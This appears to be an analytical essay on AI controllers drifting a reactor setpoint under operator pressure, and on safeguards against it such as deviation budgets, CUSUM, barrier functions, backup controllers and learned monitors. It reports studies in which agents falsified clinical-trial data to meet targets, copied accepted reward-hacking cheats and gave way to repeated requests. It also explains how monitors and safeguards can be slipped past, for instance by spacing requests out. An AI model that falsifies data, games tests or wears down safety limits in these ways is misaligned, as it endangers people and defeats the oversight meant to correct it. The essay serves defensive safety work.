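P is the pressure, and λ is how heavily the agent weighs a violation. The agent misses its goal with probability f if it obeys the rule, and with a lower probability g if it breaks the rule. Breaking the rule is the better option for the agent whenever P × (f − g) is greater than λ. If obeying the rule guarantees failure and breaking it guarantees success, then f is 1 and g is 0, and the agent breaks the rule as soon as P exceeds λ.

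In this model, pressure (P) grows with the work still to do divided by the time or other resources left, and urgent language multiplies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 2 and a batch needs six more hours with only four left before the deadline. Ignoring differences in how sensitive models are, P is 1.5 and the agent holds firm. If the operator's urgency then multiplies P by 1.5, it rises to 2.25, above λ, and the agent gives way even though the operator has offered no better argument. Jiang and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual and don't estimate P or λ for any real model, so the example only illustrates how a small increase in pressure could change a decision.

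The model has a consequence for the seven requests that the paper does not discuss. If the only rule is the operating limit of 195 °C, the first five requests break no rule, so the second term is zero and the agent grants them even under very slight pressure. An agent that could withstand any amount of pleading would preserve the 15 degrees between the limit and the runaway point, but it would still give up the 15 degrees below the limit. To preserve those as well, it needs a rule that limits the total change.

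### Performance targets

A performance target can put pressure on an agent even when nobody is pleading with it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces 40 scenarios in which an agent has a target and rules that make the target harder to meet. A 2026 revision covers twelve models.

In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 meet the laboratory cut-off of 10.0. The other 25 all have a value of 10.5. The model MiniMax-M2.7 treated the 25 values as possible data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with lower numbers. It described the change as a data quality correction.

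The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. It was 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nine of the twelve models were at 25% or higher. Claude had no deliberate violations in 80 runs across 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 9% of such scenarios.

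Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only described how desirable the target was. The agent broke the rules only under the order in 50 pairs, and only under the softer wording in 30. An operator who mentions that it would be great to finish by six may therefore be applying as much pressure as one who insists on it.

Most of the models could recognise the problem afterwards. Li, Fung and colleagues showed each model its own violations and asked it to judge them. Of the eleven models that had any, seven condemned at least 82% of them. Finding misconduct in a finished record is easier than noticing it in the middle of a task, so this doesn't prove that the agents recognised the violations at the time. But it fits the poor results Jiang and Tang got when they asked agents to reflect on their plans.

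The setting also mattered. Two scenarios involved nearly the same work, checking experimental data against statistical thresholds, but the models manipulated the results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. An agent that behaves well in one plant, or under one job description, may not do so in another.

In the clinical trial case, the agent changed the data that the eligibility check used. An AI controller with permission to edit the reference value of 180 °C could do the equivalent. Every later test of total change would then pass, and temperature readings alone wouldn't reveal the edit.

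### Accepted breaches as precedents

Human crews learn from what their colleagues have got away with, and AI agents apparently do too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty automatic test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

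When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Among agents that found a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. A single accepted cheat caused most of the increase. For GPT-4.1, one raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%.

Withdrawing the approval helped only partly. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the rejected work in the record still cheated.

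Agents may copy from the record because the accepted label acts as permission, or because the record shows them how to do something they might not have worked out themselves. Only the first reason would apply to a setpoint, since nobody needs instructions for entering 198. A controller might therefore be less likely to copy a setpoint of 198 °C logged as refused than Vaid's programming agents were to copy rejected code. If the log shows 198 °C as accepted, however, the label may still act as permission.

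The timing of a warning seems to matter. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. By analogy, an engineer's warning would do more good before the first breach of the limit than after several approvals.

Vaid also tested something like a handover. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was only 39%. Starting a new session might clear a bad habit in the same way, but it wouldn't help if the controller began the session by reading a log full of approvals, as a sensible controller would.

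Some models resist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All these tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### What nobody has tested

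No published test seems to put a current model in charge of physical equipment and give it a series of small, reasonable requests from an operator under pressure, but several studies each cover part of that situation.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to matching the reactor's run of requests. A simulated office worker asks an agent for a series of harmless file edits and then for something risky, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Across nine models, the agent left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. But the last request in these chains is risky in itself, whereas the reactor's seventh request is worded just like its first. The overall rate also doesn't show how much the gradual approach contributed, since some models might have agreed to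 the risky request straight away.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), however, reports that agents handled a harmful request more safely when ordinary, unrelated work came before it. The two results could both hold if harmless edits that lead up to a risky one have a different effect from unrelated work. Neither result covers requests that are harmful only in combination.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 110 well-meant office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. For example, a manager might ask for a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off the shared calendar. Each model tried each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. The team built the tasks from ones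 that an earlier OpenAI model usually got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary office requests.

These are single requests, but the inconsistency matters for drift. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once in 51.8% of the tasks, so in about 43% of the tasks it was safe on some attempts and unsafe on others. Operators who get a refusal often ask again. If an agent correctly refuses a request nine times out of ten, and each answer is independent of the last, someone who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting at least one yes. Within a single conversation the answers wouldn't be independent, because the agent could see its earlier refusals. Seeing them might make it more likely to refuse again, or the repeated requests might make it more likely to give in.

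Studies with industrial equipment have mostly looked at faults. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their agents on failed pumps, lost cooling and a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, and Joo and Kim's agents pursued fixed goals with no operator asking for more. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, with a rule-based check between the model and the column. In one large set of runs, 534 of the check's 590 interventions arose because the product specification was right at a safety limit, so they are little evidence of how the model would respond to a person.

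*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), one of these studies, found the opposite of drift in a language model supervising a simulated chemical plant with a pressure trip at 3,000 kPa. In the 15 episodes where the plant would otherwise have tripped, the model kept the average peak pressure at 2,774 kPa by running about 19% less fresh feed. The average peak was slightly higher, at 2,797 kPa, under a full automatic control scheme tuned for that plant. A model with no one pressing it for output may therefore choose a wider margin than conventional controls do. It is still unknown how the model would respond to a late batch and a persistent operator.

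*SayDo* (2026) compares how models respond to hazards in ordinary chat and when controlling a robot, and includes a condition with pushback. It cites earlier work in which models refused a harmful instruction in chat but then carried it out in a robot control loop. A controller's sensible answers to questions about drift are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle the setpoint.

Another problem is the age of the models. Jiang and Tang's most striking result comes from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and Cong and colleagues' main evaluator was a smaller version of it. However, newer models showed no measurable improvement in the performance-target scenarios. The violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok. In the other seven families, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

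Researchers could easily build a direct test by connecting current models to a simulated reactor and comparing seven requests for 3-degree changes with a single request for a 21-degree change. They could run each version with and without a late batch, and with and without the starting value on display. If showing the starting value stopped the drift, the agents had been missing the total change. If they kept granting requests even with the starting value on display, and mainly when the batch was late, the cause would be pressure.

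## Tracking total change and enforcing a fixed limit

A plant does not have to wait for that experiment. Whether an AI agent misses the total or gives way to pressure, a few lines of ordinary software can add up the changes and get the same sum even when a batch is late. The software has to sit between the AI controller and the plant so that every new setpoint the controller sends passes through it.

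### Deviation budgets

A deviation budget caps the distance between the setpoint and the reference value. For the invented reactor, with a reference value of 180 °C and a budget of 6 degrees, the procedure is short:

1. An engineer stores the reference value where neither the operator nor the AI controller can change it.
2. When a request arrives, the software works out the setpoint it would produce and subtracts the reference value.
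3. If the difference is 6 degrees or less, the request goes on to any other checks.
4. If the difference is larger, the setpoint stays where it is and the software sends the request to someone else for approval.

The first request gives a difference of 3 degrees and the second gives 6, so both pass. The third would give 9, so it goes for approval and the reactor stays at 186 °C, 24 degrees below runaway. After n requests of d degrees each, a step check reduces the starting margin M to M − nd, while a budget of B leaves at least M − B regardless of the number of requests.

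In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other security agencies ask plants to maintain a "known good state" or thresholds for safe behaviour. For a single setting, the simplest version of this is a reference value.

The software should hold the setpoint in step 4, because a warning alone is a weak defence. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this might fall to one in a hundred.

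Approval should widen the budget without changing the reference value. If an engineer allows 189 °C for one night, the software can record a budget of 9 degrees until morning, still measured from 180 °C. If the approval changed the reference value to 189 °C instead, the next two requests would pass automatically and take the reactor to 195 °C.

The setpoint's distance from its reference value is a better measure of lost margin than the total size of all changes. If an operator starts at the reference value, raises the temperature by 3 degrees, lowers it by 3 and raises it by 3 again, the setpoint is only 3 degrees from the reference value, but the changes add up to 9. Counting every change would also use up part of the limit when operators turn the heat back down, which they already have little reason to do.

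Measuring the setpoint's distance from 180 degrees also keeps the allowance from resetting each shift. If the setpoint is at 186 when the evening crew arrives, the 6-degree allowance is already used up, and the crew can't raise the setpoint further without approval. If the software instead adds up changes and clears the total at each handover, every crew can raise the setpoint another 6 degrees. The reactor can then reach 186 degrees by the end of the first shift, 192 by the end of the second and 198 by the end of the third, which is above its operating limit.

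A count that fades with time has a similar weakness. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested monitors of this kind on 20 recordings of a coding agent. One monitor's running total of the agent's errors halved every 150 seconds. With no time between actions, the total passed the alarm level in all 20 recordings and mostly stayed there, but with 60 seconds or more between the same actions, it never reached that level.

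The silent case is the more worrying one for a plant because operators may make requests an hour apart. Suppose the reactor's count halves every hour and the operator asks for 3 degrees every hour. The count after each request is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it never reaches 6 however high the setpoint climbs, so the monitor would let the requests through. If the operator makes the same requests every ten minutes, the third takes the count to about 8, and the monitor would stop the operator.

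### The cumulative sum test

A budget measures how far the setpoint has moved, but it can't show whether several changes in a row have gone the same way. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects such a run. The software keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each request:

new S = the larger of 0 and S + x − k.

Here x is the requested change and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The software raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen alarm level. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies a version of this test to networks of AI agents and resets S to zero after each alarm. It argues that adjusting the alarm level can keep the long-run false alarm rate at a chosen value, and that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the alarm level.

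With an allowance of k = 1 and an alarm threshold of 6, the reactor's first three requests raise the score to 2, 4 and 6, so the third triggers the alarm. Smaller steps take much longer to detect because the allowance removes a larger share of each one.

| Size of each request | Cumulative sum alarm | Setpoint that request would give | Request the 6-degree budget stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 3rd request | 189 °C | 3rd |
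| 2 degrees | 6th request | 192 °C | 4th |
| 1.5 degrees | 12th request | 198 °C | 5th |
| 1 degree | never | | 7th |

Requests for 1 degree never raise the score above zero, so the test can't replace the budget. The test is more useful when the budget is large. If an engineer has approved a 15-degree budget for a difficult batch, the test still alerts someone at the third request in a row.

SAS, a statistical software company, describes a common way to choose k and the alarm level based on the average number of samples before an alarm. That number should be high while the process is on target and low once it moves off target. Suppose ordinary requests are equally likely to raise or lower the temperature by 3 degrees. An alarm set at 6 then goes off only after three increases in a row, which takes 14 requests on average, or two shifts at seven requests per shift. Setting the alarm at 10 raises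 the average to 52 requests, but a steady climb then doesn't trigger it until the fifth request, when the reactor would reach 195 °C.

The test can also raise an alarm when the reactor is cooler than usual. If an operator lowers the setpoint to 170 °C and then requests three increases of 3 degrees, the score reaches 6 at 179 °C. The alarm correctly detects the run of increases, but that isn't a reason to refuse the third one. A person should review the pattern before the software blocks a request.

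### Control barrier functions

A check against the operating limit allows a jump from 180 to 195 °C in one request. A control barrier function makes the permitted steps smaller as the limit gets closer. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. For the reactor, h can be the distance from the setpoint to the operating limit, which starts at 15 degrees. The software accepts a change only if

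next h ≥ (1 − g) × present h,

where g is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this rule and notes that a smaller g keeps the system further from the edge. When g is 1, the rule becomes an ordinary check against the limit.

With g = 0.2, each change may use at most a fifth of the remaining distance. The largest first step is 3 degrees, which leaves 12. The next is 2.4 degrees, which leaves 9.6, and the one after that is 1.92. The operator's second request for 3 degrees breaks the rule, so the software can refuse it or reduce it to 2.4.

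*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a one-line proof that the setpoint stays within the limit. If the system obeys the rule at every step, then after n steps h is at least (1 − g)ⁿ times its starting value. For the reactor, that lower bound is 15 × 0.8ⁿ, which approaches zero but never falls below it.

The guarantee requires that the controller always have a permitted action. When the limit applies to a setpoint, it always has one, because it can leave the setpoint unchanged. Limiting the actual temperature is harder, because if the cooling fails, there may be no command that keeps the reactor below 195 °C.

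The same formula shows why the rule doesn't prevent drift. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) points out that the lower bound on h shrinks exponentially. After seven steps of the largest permitted size, the reactor is at about 191.9 °C and only 3.1 of the original 15 degrees of margin remain. A 6-degree budget would have stopped the third step. The barrier is still useful after someone approves more change, because the setpoint then approaches the limit gradually and the crew has time to see how the reactor responds.

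Engineers also have to match g to how often the controller can make changes. With g = 0.2, an AI controller that made the largest permitted change every minute would use up more than 95% of the distance in 14 minutes. To limit changes made every minute to at most a fifth of the distance per hour, g would have to be about 0.0037.

The process also keeps changing between checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) adds an allowance for the most the system could change before the next check. The reactor needs one too, because its temperature can swing 6 degrees above the setpoint even when no one has requested a change.

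#### Combining heat and coolant

Nothing restricts h to a single setting. It can measure the distance between the top of a normal swing and the runaway point, which each 5% cut in coolant lowers by 3 degrees:

h = (210 − 3c) − 6 − T.

T is the temperature setpoint and c is the number of 5% coolant cuts. At 180 °C with full coolant, h is 24. A 3-degree increase and a 5% coolant cut each reduce h by 3, so they count equally under the rule, even if different people ask for them.

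| Change | Setpoint | Coolant cut | h afterwards | Most the next change may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 °C | 0% | 24 | 4.8 |
| Heat up 3 degrees | 183 °C | 0% | 21 | 4.2 |
| Coolant down 5% | 183 °C | 5% | 18 | 3.6 |
| Heat up 3 degrees | 186 °C | 5% | 15 | 3.0 |
| Coolant down 5% | 186 °C | 10% | 12 | 2.4 |

The software refuses the next request of either kind, although the temperature is 9 degrees below its operating limit and the coolant cut is half of what its limit allows. Separate checks on temperature and coolant would have let both changes continue.

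This combined rule still wrongly accepts one change, the second coolant cut, which moves the runaway point below the trip setting, so the trip would act too late. The software also needs a condition that keeps the runaway point above the trip setting. It would then refuse the second cut unless an engineer first lowered the trip setting. Combining settings works only for the dangers engineers have thought to include, and only if their figure of 3 degrees per cut is right.

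### Backup controllers and independent trips

The checks above are software and can have bugs, so a plant needs protection that works even if the AI controller and its checks both fail.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. The main controller is complex and not fully verified, so a simpler, verified backup is always ready to take over. A monitor checks for imminent danger, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for systems built on large AI models, since testing and verification before use can't rule out unanticipated behaviour.

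In the reactor, the backup could be a conventional control loop that restores full coolant and brings the temperature back to 180 °C. CISA likewise advises plants to make sure they can return any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control.

The backup has to take over while it can still bring the temperature under control. Suppose the temperature can climb another 8 °C before the extra cooling takes effect. With full coolant, runaway begins at 210 °C, so the backup must take over by 202 °C. With 15% less coolant, runaway begins at 201 °C, so the backup must take over by 193 °C, and a switching point fixed at 202 °C would be too late.

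*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots with several backup controllers to choose from. While running, the system recalculates the region from which a backup can recover. It kept the robot safe in tests with injected faults. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

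They also describe a trade-off between switching to a backup and filtering each command, as a barrier function does. Filtering can cause chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth. Switching restricts the main controller to the region where engineers can prove that the backup will recover. If the proven region is small, the backup takes over unnecessarily, and a plant manager will soon want to turn it off.

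A backup controller doesn't stop drift either, because the seven requests can use up most of the margin before the switch acts.

The trip is the next line of defence, and the AI controller should have no means of changing it. HSE says that protective systems should be sufficiently independent of the control system, and that designers should prefer simple technology to complex. It also says that a trip should not reset itself without good justification. Otherwise, an AI controller could set off the trip, wait for it to reset and carry on.

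To be independent of the controller, the trip also needs its own sensors. For a control system not designed to safety standards, HSE does not accept a claimed failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the controller fails at that rate and the trip fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. But if they share a thermometer that sticks at a low reading once in 50 years, the controller keeps adding heat when it sticks and the trip does not activate. The plant can then expect an accident about once in 50 years, however reliable everything else is.

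Drift also makes an unchanged trip less protective, because the trip has to act more often. A trip that acts once a year and fails once in 100 attempts will fail about once a century. At 201 °C, a normal swing can set off the reactor's trip in any shift. If that happened three times a day, the same trip would fail after about a month on average. A crew probably wouldn't tolerate that many shutdowns, but even with one a week, the average would be about two years.

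### Learned monitors

All these methods need someone to specify what is dangerous. That is fairly easy for a reactor temperature but much harder for an AI agent that reads files, sends messages and changes settings. Researchers have therefore built monitors that learn from records of past runs which sequences of actions tend to end badly.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks three things about an agent: the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only go up. A set of 12 rules assigns each combination to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The monitor then looks up how often runs at that level reached a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if the probability is too high for that type of task.

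They collected 357 runs in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet carried out simulated office and computer tasks. They used 285 to estimate the probabilities and 72 to test the monitor. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written levels with a neural network. The network takes in the task, the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and keeps a compact summary that it updates at every step. From this it predicts the state after the action and produces two scores, one for immediate danger and one for accumulating risk. Lin and colleagues used safe runs to set the alarm thresholds, so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger an alarm. The monitor takes about 25 milliseconds per call.

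| Monitor | Test data | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | SafetyDrift | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language-model judge, current step only | SafetyDrift | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language-model judge, with three recent steps | SafetyDrift | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| DreamGuard | SafetyDrift (different split) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| DreamGuard | AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
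| DreamGuard | Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| DreamGuard | ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

Flagging runs by task type alone would have almost exactly matched the performance of SafetyDrift's monitor, which makes its result less impressive. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The monitor received the task type as well as the actions. The labels are also rough, because the classifier, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, can register that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed that data first.

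They also report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised forever. This follows largely from the model's design, in which risk can rise but not fall, so it shouldn't be read as a discovery about agents.

DreamGuard's 3.7% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The percentages fit a test with 27 safe runs and one false alarm, in which case the true rate could be as high as about 19%. Lin and colleagues did not run SafetyDrift's monitor alongside their own, so the lower figure doesn't establish which is better. The other three collections are a harder test because they concentrate on immediate dangers and because Lin and colleagues kept the thresholds from the SafetyDrift data. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitor for each new setting.

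False alarms matter more when real danger is rare, which is why CISA advises plants to compare the two rates. If harmful drift occurred in one shift out of 100, about one alarm in 13 would be real with SafetyDrift's figures, about one in five with DreamGuard's best figures, and about one in 39 with its AgentDojo figures. A crew that had to investigate 38 false alarms for each real one would probably stop investigating.

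Neither team tested its monitor on repeated changes to a machine, and there are reasons to doubt that either monitor would transfer. SafetyDrift records the most powerful tool used so far, so repeated uses of the same tool leave the agent in the same state. DreamGuard smooths its score for growing risk by averaging, and the average of seven small risks is still small. Its network might learn to add up the changes, but a budget does that without training.

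Learned monitors could help more with rules that are hard to write in advance. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots in which a language model infers the rules for a task and ordinary code enforces them. Some rules require a follow-up action within a set number of steps, such as turning off a stove. The guard reduced hazardous actions by 36.8% compared with the leading alternatives. A similar rule could make the reactor's controller remove a cold-feed correction once the feed warms up, a step human crews may forget at a handover.

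### Wrong values and legitimate changes

A budget needs a reliable reference value. That value should come from the analysis that established the safe limits, rather than from the current procedure, which may already have drifted. The record should show who approved the value and under what cooling conditions. An engineer can then question a new value by comparing it with the original as well as with last year's.

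Sensor errors affect every method here. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees low, a setpoint of 186 °C means a real temperature of 191 °C, and the budget, the cumulative sum and the barrier all work as designed but use the wrong temperature. The level instrument at Texas City similarly gave its operators false readings. When AI is changing the control logic, CISA recommends alternative sensor readings as one of the points where a person can step in.

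The cumulative sum test works best on problems like a slow sensor fault. Suppose two thermometers normally agree on average, and the software compares them once a day with an allowance of 0.5 degrees. If one starts to read a degree low, the score rises by about half a degree a day and reaches 6 in roughly twelve days, even though no single day's difference would have stood out.

Changing products causes a different problem. A new product might properly run at 188 °C, which is 8 degrees above the old reference value, so every batch would need approval. People who approve the same request every day soon stop reading it. A better design stores a separate reference value for each product, each with its own safety analysis, and loads it from an approved list when the product changes. The software also needs to confirm what is in the reactor, so that the operator cannot select a different product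 just to get a higher reference value.

Learned monitors need attention at the same time. CISA warns that changes to production can make AI models less accurate because the training data no longer resembles the plant. It also suggests that plants can move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection as they gain experience. Dropping the fixed thresholds would be a mistake when the concern is drift, because a detector trained on a month at 195 °C would treat 195 as normal and might even flag a return to 180.

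### Drift in the safeguards

The budget, the alarm level and g are also settings, and people can change them one small step at a time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe this danger in companies that use AI agents to write their own software, and call it correlated control drift. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers' workloads grow while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all weaken control. As a result, several safeguards that once made up for one another's gaps can all miss the same problem.

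The reactor's safeguards could loosen in this way over a year. Too many requests need approval, so an engineer raises the budget from 6 to 9 degrees. The cumulative sum alarm keeps going off, so someone raises its threshold from 6 to 10. Operators find the barrier slow, so someone raises g from 0.2 to 0.3. Before these changes, the barrier stopped the second request for 3 degrees, and the budget and alarm stopped the third. Now the barrier stops the third, the budget stops the fourth, and the alarm doesn't go off until the fifth.

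Review doesn't necessarily catch this. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code review examines individual changes and not their combined effect on a company's protection, which makes it a step check on the safeguards. As with temperature, the plant can store the original settings of every safeguard, measure the total change from them, and require new approval when several have loosened together.

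Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors check the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and whether reviewers can keep up with the work. An expiry date on each exception would also help, because nobody would have to remember to withdraw it. They noticed that the published frameworks name someone who may expand an AI system's deployment but no one who may reduce it. A plant could make the same mistake by specifying who can raise a budget but not who can lower it.

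Safeguards can weaken suddenly when a company replaces its AI model, because the new model may behave differently while the monitors remain calibrated to the old one. The AI's own output can also gradually change the standard used to judge it. As agents write more of a company's code and tests, reviewers increasingly compare new work with older work by the same agents. Similarly, a monitor in a plant might learn what normal operation looks like from months of data produced by the controller it is supposed to check.

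The mechanisms in this analysis are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and used a language model to suggest some of the candidate patterns. They say only the companies have the records to confirm whether such drift is occurring.

A plant could use statistical tests to look for it in those records. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) already applies cumulative sums to how surprising an agent's behaviour is. The plant could apply the same test to the share of requests its AI controller approves each week. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can occur in an AI system's refusal policy, and cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that keep learning. An approval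 rate may therefore need a new baseline after a planned change to the model. The 180 °C reference value doesn't need one, because changing the model doesn't change the reaction's chemistry.

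## How the controller should answer a well-meant request

A deviation budget determines whether the controller may grant a request, but an operator with a late batch also needs a useful answer. Refusing the first 3 degrees would reduce production to prevent a change that is probably harmless, while granting them without comment would let 183 °C become the crew's new normal. The controller should instead change its reply as the total deviation grows, granting early requests without extra work for the operator and involving another person in later ones.

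### Five replies in one shift

The invented reactor again has a reference value of 180 °C, a budget of 6 degrees, an operating limit of 195 °C and full coolant flow.

| Request | What triggers the reply | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| 180 to 183 °C | The total is no more than half the budget | "Set to 183 °C, which is 3 degrees above the approved 180." |
| 183 to 186 °C | The total is more than half the budget but still within it | "Set to 186 °C. That uses all 6 degrees allowed without approval. Normal swings now reach 192, and runaway begins at 210." |
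| 186 to 189 °C | The total would exceed the budget | "Holding at 186 °C. Three more degrees would save about 22 minutes. Preparing the discharge line now would save 25. Do that instead?" |
| 189 °C again | The operator still wants more heat | "Holding at 186 °C. The duty engineer has the request and the current readings. How much heat will the whole batch need?" |
| Later, 198 °C | The setpoint would pass the operating limit | "Holding at 189 °C. The limit is 195, and nobody can change it during a shift. Cooling and shutdown are available at once." |

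The first two replies show the operator the total change, because the operator would naturally compare the new setting with the one from an hour ago. The second also gives the top of a normal swing, because "24 degrees left" on its own could sound like an offer to go 24 degrees higher.

The third reply addresses the deadline. By HSE's rule of thumb, 3 degrees speed up the reaction by a factor of about 1.23, so a reaction with two hours to go would finish about 22 minutes early. If the crew can save more time than that by preparing the discharge line early, they don't need the extra heat. The controller should take its alternatives from a list that engineers have approved, since a language model might otherwise suggest something like skipping a cleaning step.

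When the operator still wants more heat, the controller asks for the total increase, because an engineer can also drift by approving small requests one at a time. An engineer will think harder about a single request for 195 °C until six o'clock, 15 degrees above the reference value, than about three separate requests for 3 degrees each. Here the engineer allows 189 °C until the batch ends, so the controller holds that temperature in its last reply.

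The controller should also decline some requests that stay within every limit, such as the second 5% cut in coolant, because that cut would make the trip act too late.

Ordinary software should choose the reply and leave only the wording to the language model. Otherwise, an operator who asks again more urgently might get a different answer to the same calculation. The software should accept an operator's reason when a measurement supports it. For example, if a thermometer confirms that the feed is cold, the software can allow a correction that engineers approved in advance and end it when the feed warms up.

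For every request, including those it refuses, the software records:

- who asked, when, and for what reason
- the setpoint before and after, and its distance from the reference value
- the coolant flow and the calculated runaway point
- the reply, any approver, and the time when the approval ends.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies adds that logs should identify the AI separately from any human user or ordinary machine account. A reader can then see whether the operator chose 186 °C or the AI proposed it.

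### What official guidance and OpenAI expect

CISA and its partners advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision), because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They note that plants typically use language models in business and planning systems, and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. Where an AI only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes.

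This advice is mainly about AI errors, which operators are supposed to catch by supplying context. But in the reactor, the operator is the one asking for more heat. Having that same person confirm each step would add very little protection, so the plant needs a second person who isn't waiting for the batch to do it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, OpenAI argues that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

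If a plant built its controller on an OpenAI model, the plant would be the developer and the operator would be the user. Each principle in OpenAI's Model Spec has a level that determines who can change it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). The new version requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user or harm others beyond what the request implies. But it also moved this principle from the top level, which no instruction can override, to the user level. An operator might therefore be able to waive it, so the 195 °C limit belongs in the developer's instructions and, above all, in software outside the model.

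The same revision added a top-level principle on oversight. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, and must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. It should raise disagreements through proper channels. For the reactor, this principle supports sending a disputed request to an engineer and rules out resisting an order to stop.

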